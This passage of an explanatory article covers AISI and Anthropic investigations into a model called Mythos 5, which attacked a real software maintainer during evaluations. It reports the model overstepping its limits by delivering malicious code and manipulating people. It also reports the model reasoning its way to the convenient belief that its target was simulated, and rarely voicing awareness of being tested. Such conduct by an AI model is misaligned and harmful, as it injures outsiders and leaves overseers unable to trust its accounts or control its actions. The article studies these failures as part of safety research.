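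The models could recognise the harm when someone asked, but often acted as if they hadn't. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The copies that answered questions were not the ones that attacked, so the experiment doesn't show a single copy saying that it was about to harm someone and then doing so.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. If so, questioning an agent after an incident may prompt it to think more carefully than it did during the task, and the investigator will then overestimate how much the agent had considered at the time.

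AISI found a similar gap in a larger evaluation with 100 invented scenarios. In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility in its chain of thought that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it reliably acts as its developers intend). When the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, 45% of its answers described it as at least partly such a test. The model may have worked this out only when asked, like the models that could find planted hints by rereading.

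### The case for motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, and that its motive was probably to complete the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated, then counted how often each appeared:

- In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the maintainer's project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file.
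- In 49%, it cited the maintainer's invitation to contribute, which is also common.
- In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.
- In 2%, it cited an issue or code change that it had posted itself.

Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so the errors don't look like simple incompetence. The errors all supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack progressed. AISI had another model, Claude Opus 5, judge the new evidence in 25 of these runs. Opus 5 rated it as evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, neutral in six and evidence for a link in one.

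Part of the pattern may come from how AISI looked for it. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they could spot a bad argument for a simulation more easily than a bad argument against one. A model that usually concludes that someone is simulated will also give few arguments, good or bad, for the opposite view. And some of the arguments for a simulation may have a little merit, since an exercise designer might well plant a file for AI assistants as bait.

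The drift during the attack is harder to explain away, because the model changed its answer while the evidence mostly pointed the other way. Anthropic found a similar drift in the earlier incident, with different questions and a different target. Together, the two investigations are good evidence that the model's reasoning favoured the conclusion it needed. They don't show whether the model was in any sense aware of this, and Anthropic found no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading.

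Järviniemi and colleagues say they relied heavily on chains of thought and answers to questions, and that it is unclear how to verify material from the models under investigation. They also say they could not have understood the incident without the chain of thought. Their counts of how often models continued attacking depend less on the models' own accounts, though another Claude model classified the results and simulated the computers.

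Newer Claude models attack much less often. In AISI's invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious software to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

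Asking the newer models for their reasons wouldn't settle this. Their main reasons for holding back were that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, and a model that had learned to behave well in tests could give the same reasons. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as not being able to create an account. This is less reassuring, but it gives an overseer a specific warning that the model might attack if the obstacle disappeared.

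### The model's motives and the managers' decisions

Some critics object to how much these investigations focus on what the model believed. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a suspicion that developers promote stories of "rogue" AI to avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea of a conspiracy and doesn't think the companies are setting their models up to fail.

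The objection has merit even if nobody conspired. People chose to connect AISI's exercise to the internet and to run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had not realised that they needed to tell the models not to manipulate people. In Anthropic's incidents, none of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. These would have been mistakes even if Mythos 5 had sincerely believed that everything was simulated.

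AISI acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed operational security as well as motivated reasoning, and the company later said that properly isolating the exercises would have prevented its incidents. But both organisations want to know how models behave when such precautions fail. AISI (2026) adds that this matters outside testing because people increasingly let models carry out long tasks unsupervised.

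Studying the model's reasoning also led Anthropic to re-examine a decision by its own staff. While training Mythos 5, the company made two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately. On these tasks, training rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it as Mythos 5. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

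Accepting the explanation given in July would have made this discovery less likely. If the model had attacked only because it reasonably mistook the internet for a simulation, the obvious remedy would have been to fix the connection. Doubting that explanation gave Anthropic a reason to examine the training. The objection is therefore right about who should answer for the incidents, but wrong that research into the model's motives distracts from that question.

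Anthropic still couldn't identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. One possible contributor is that many training tasks are simulated, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation will usually be right. OpenAI also had no satisfying explanation for a case it reported in October 2026. Admitting this is more useful to an overseer than offering a plausible story, because it leaves the cause open to further investigation.

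Anthropic's account of why it chose the second version is itself an after-the-fact explanation, from a company with a reputation to protect. The company says the drop in test scores was within the variation it had seen between earlier training runs, and that it was unsure of the quality of the tasks it removed. Outsiders would need the original scores and the staff's messages to check this.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, may be able to do so. It agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR access to the transcripts of its own incident for an independent review, which had not yet happened when AISI published its findings.
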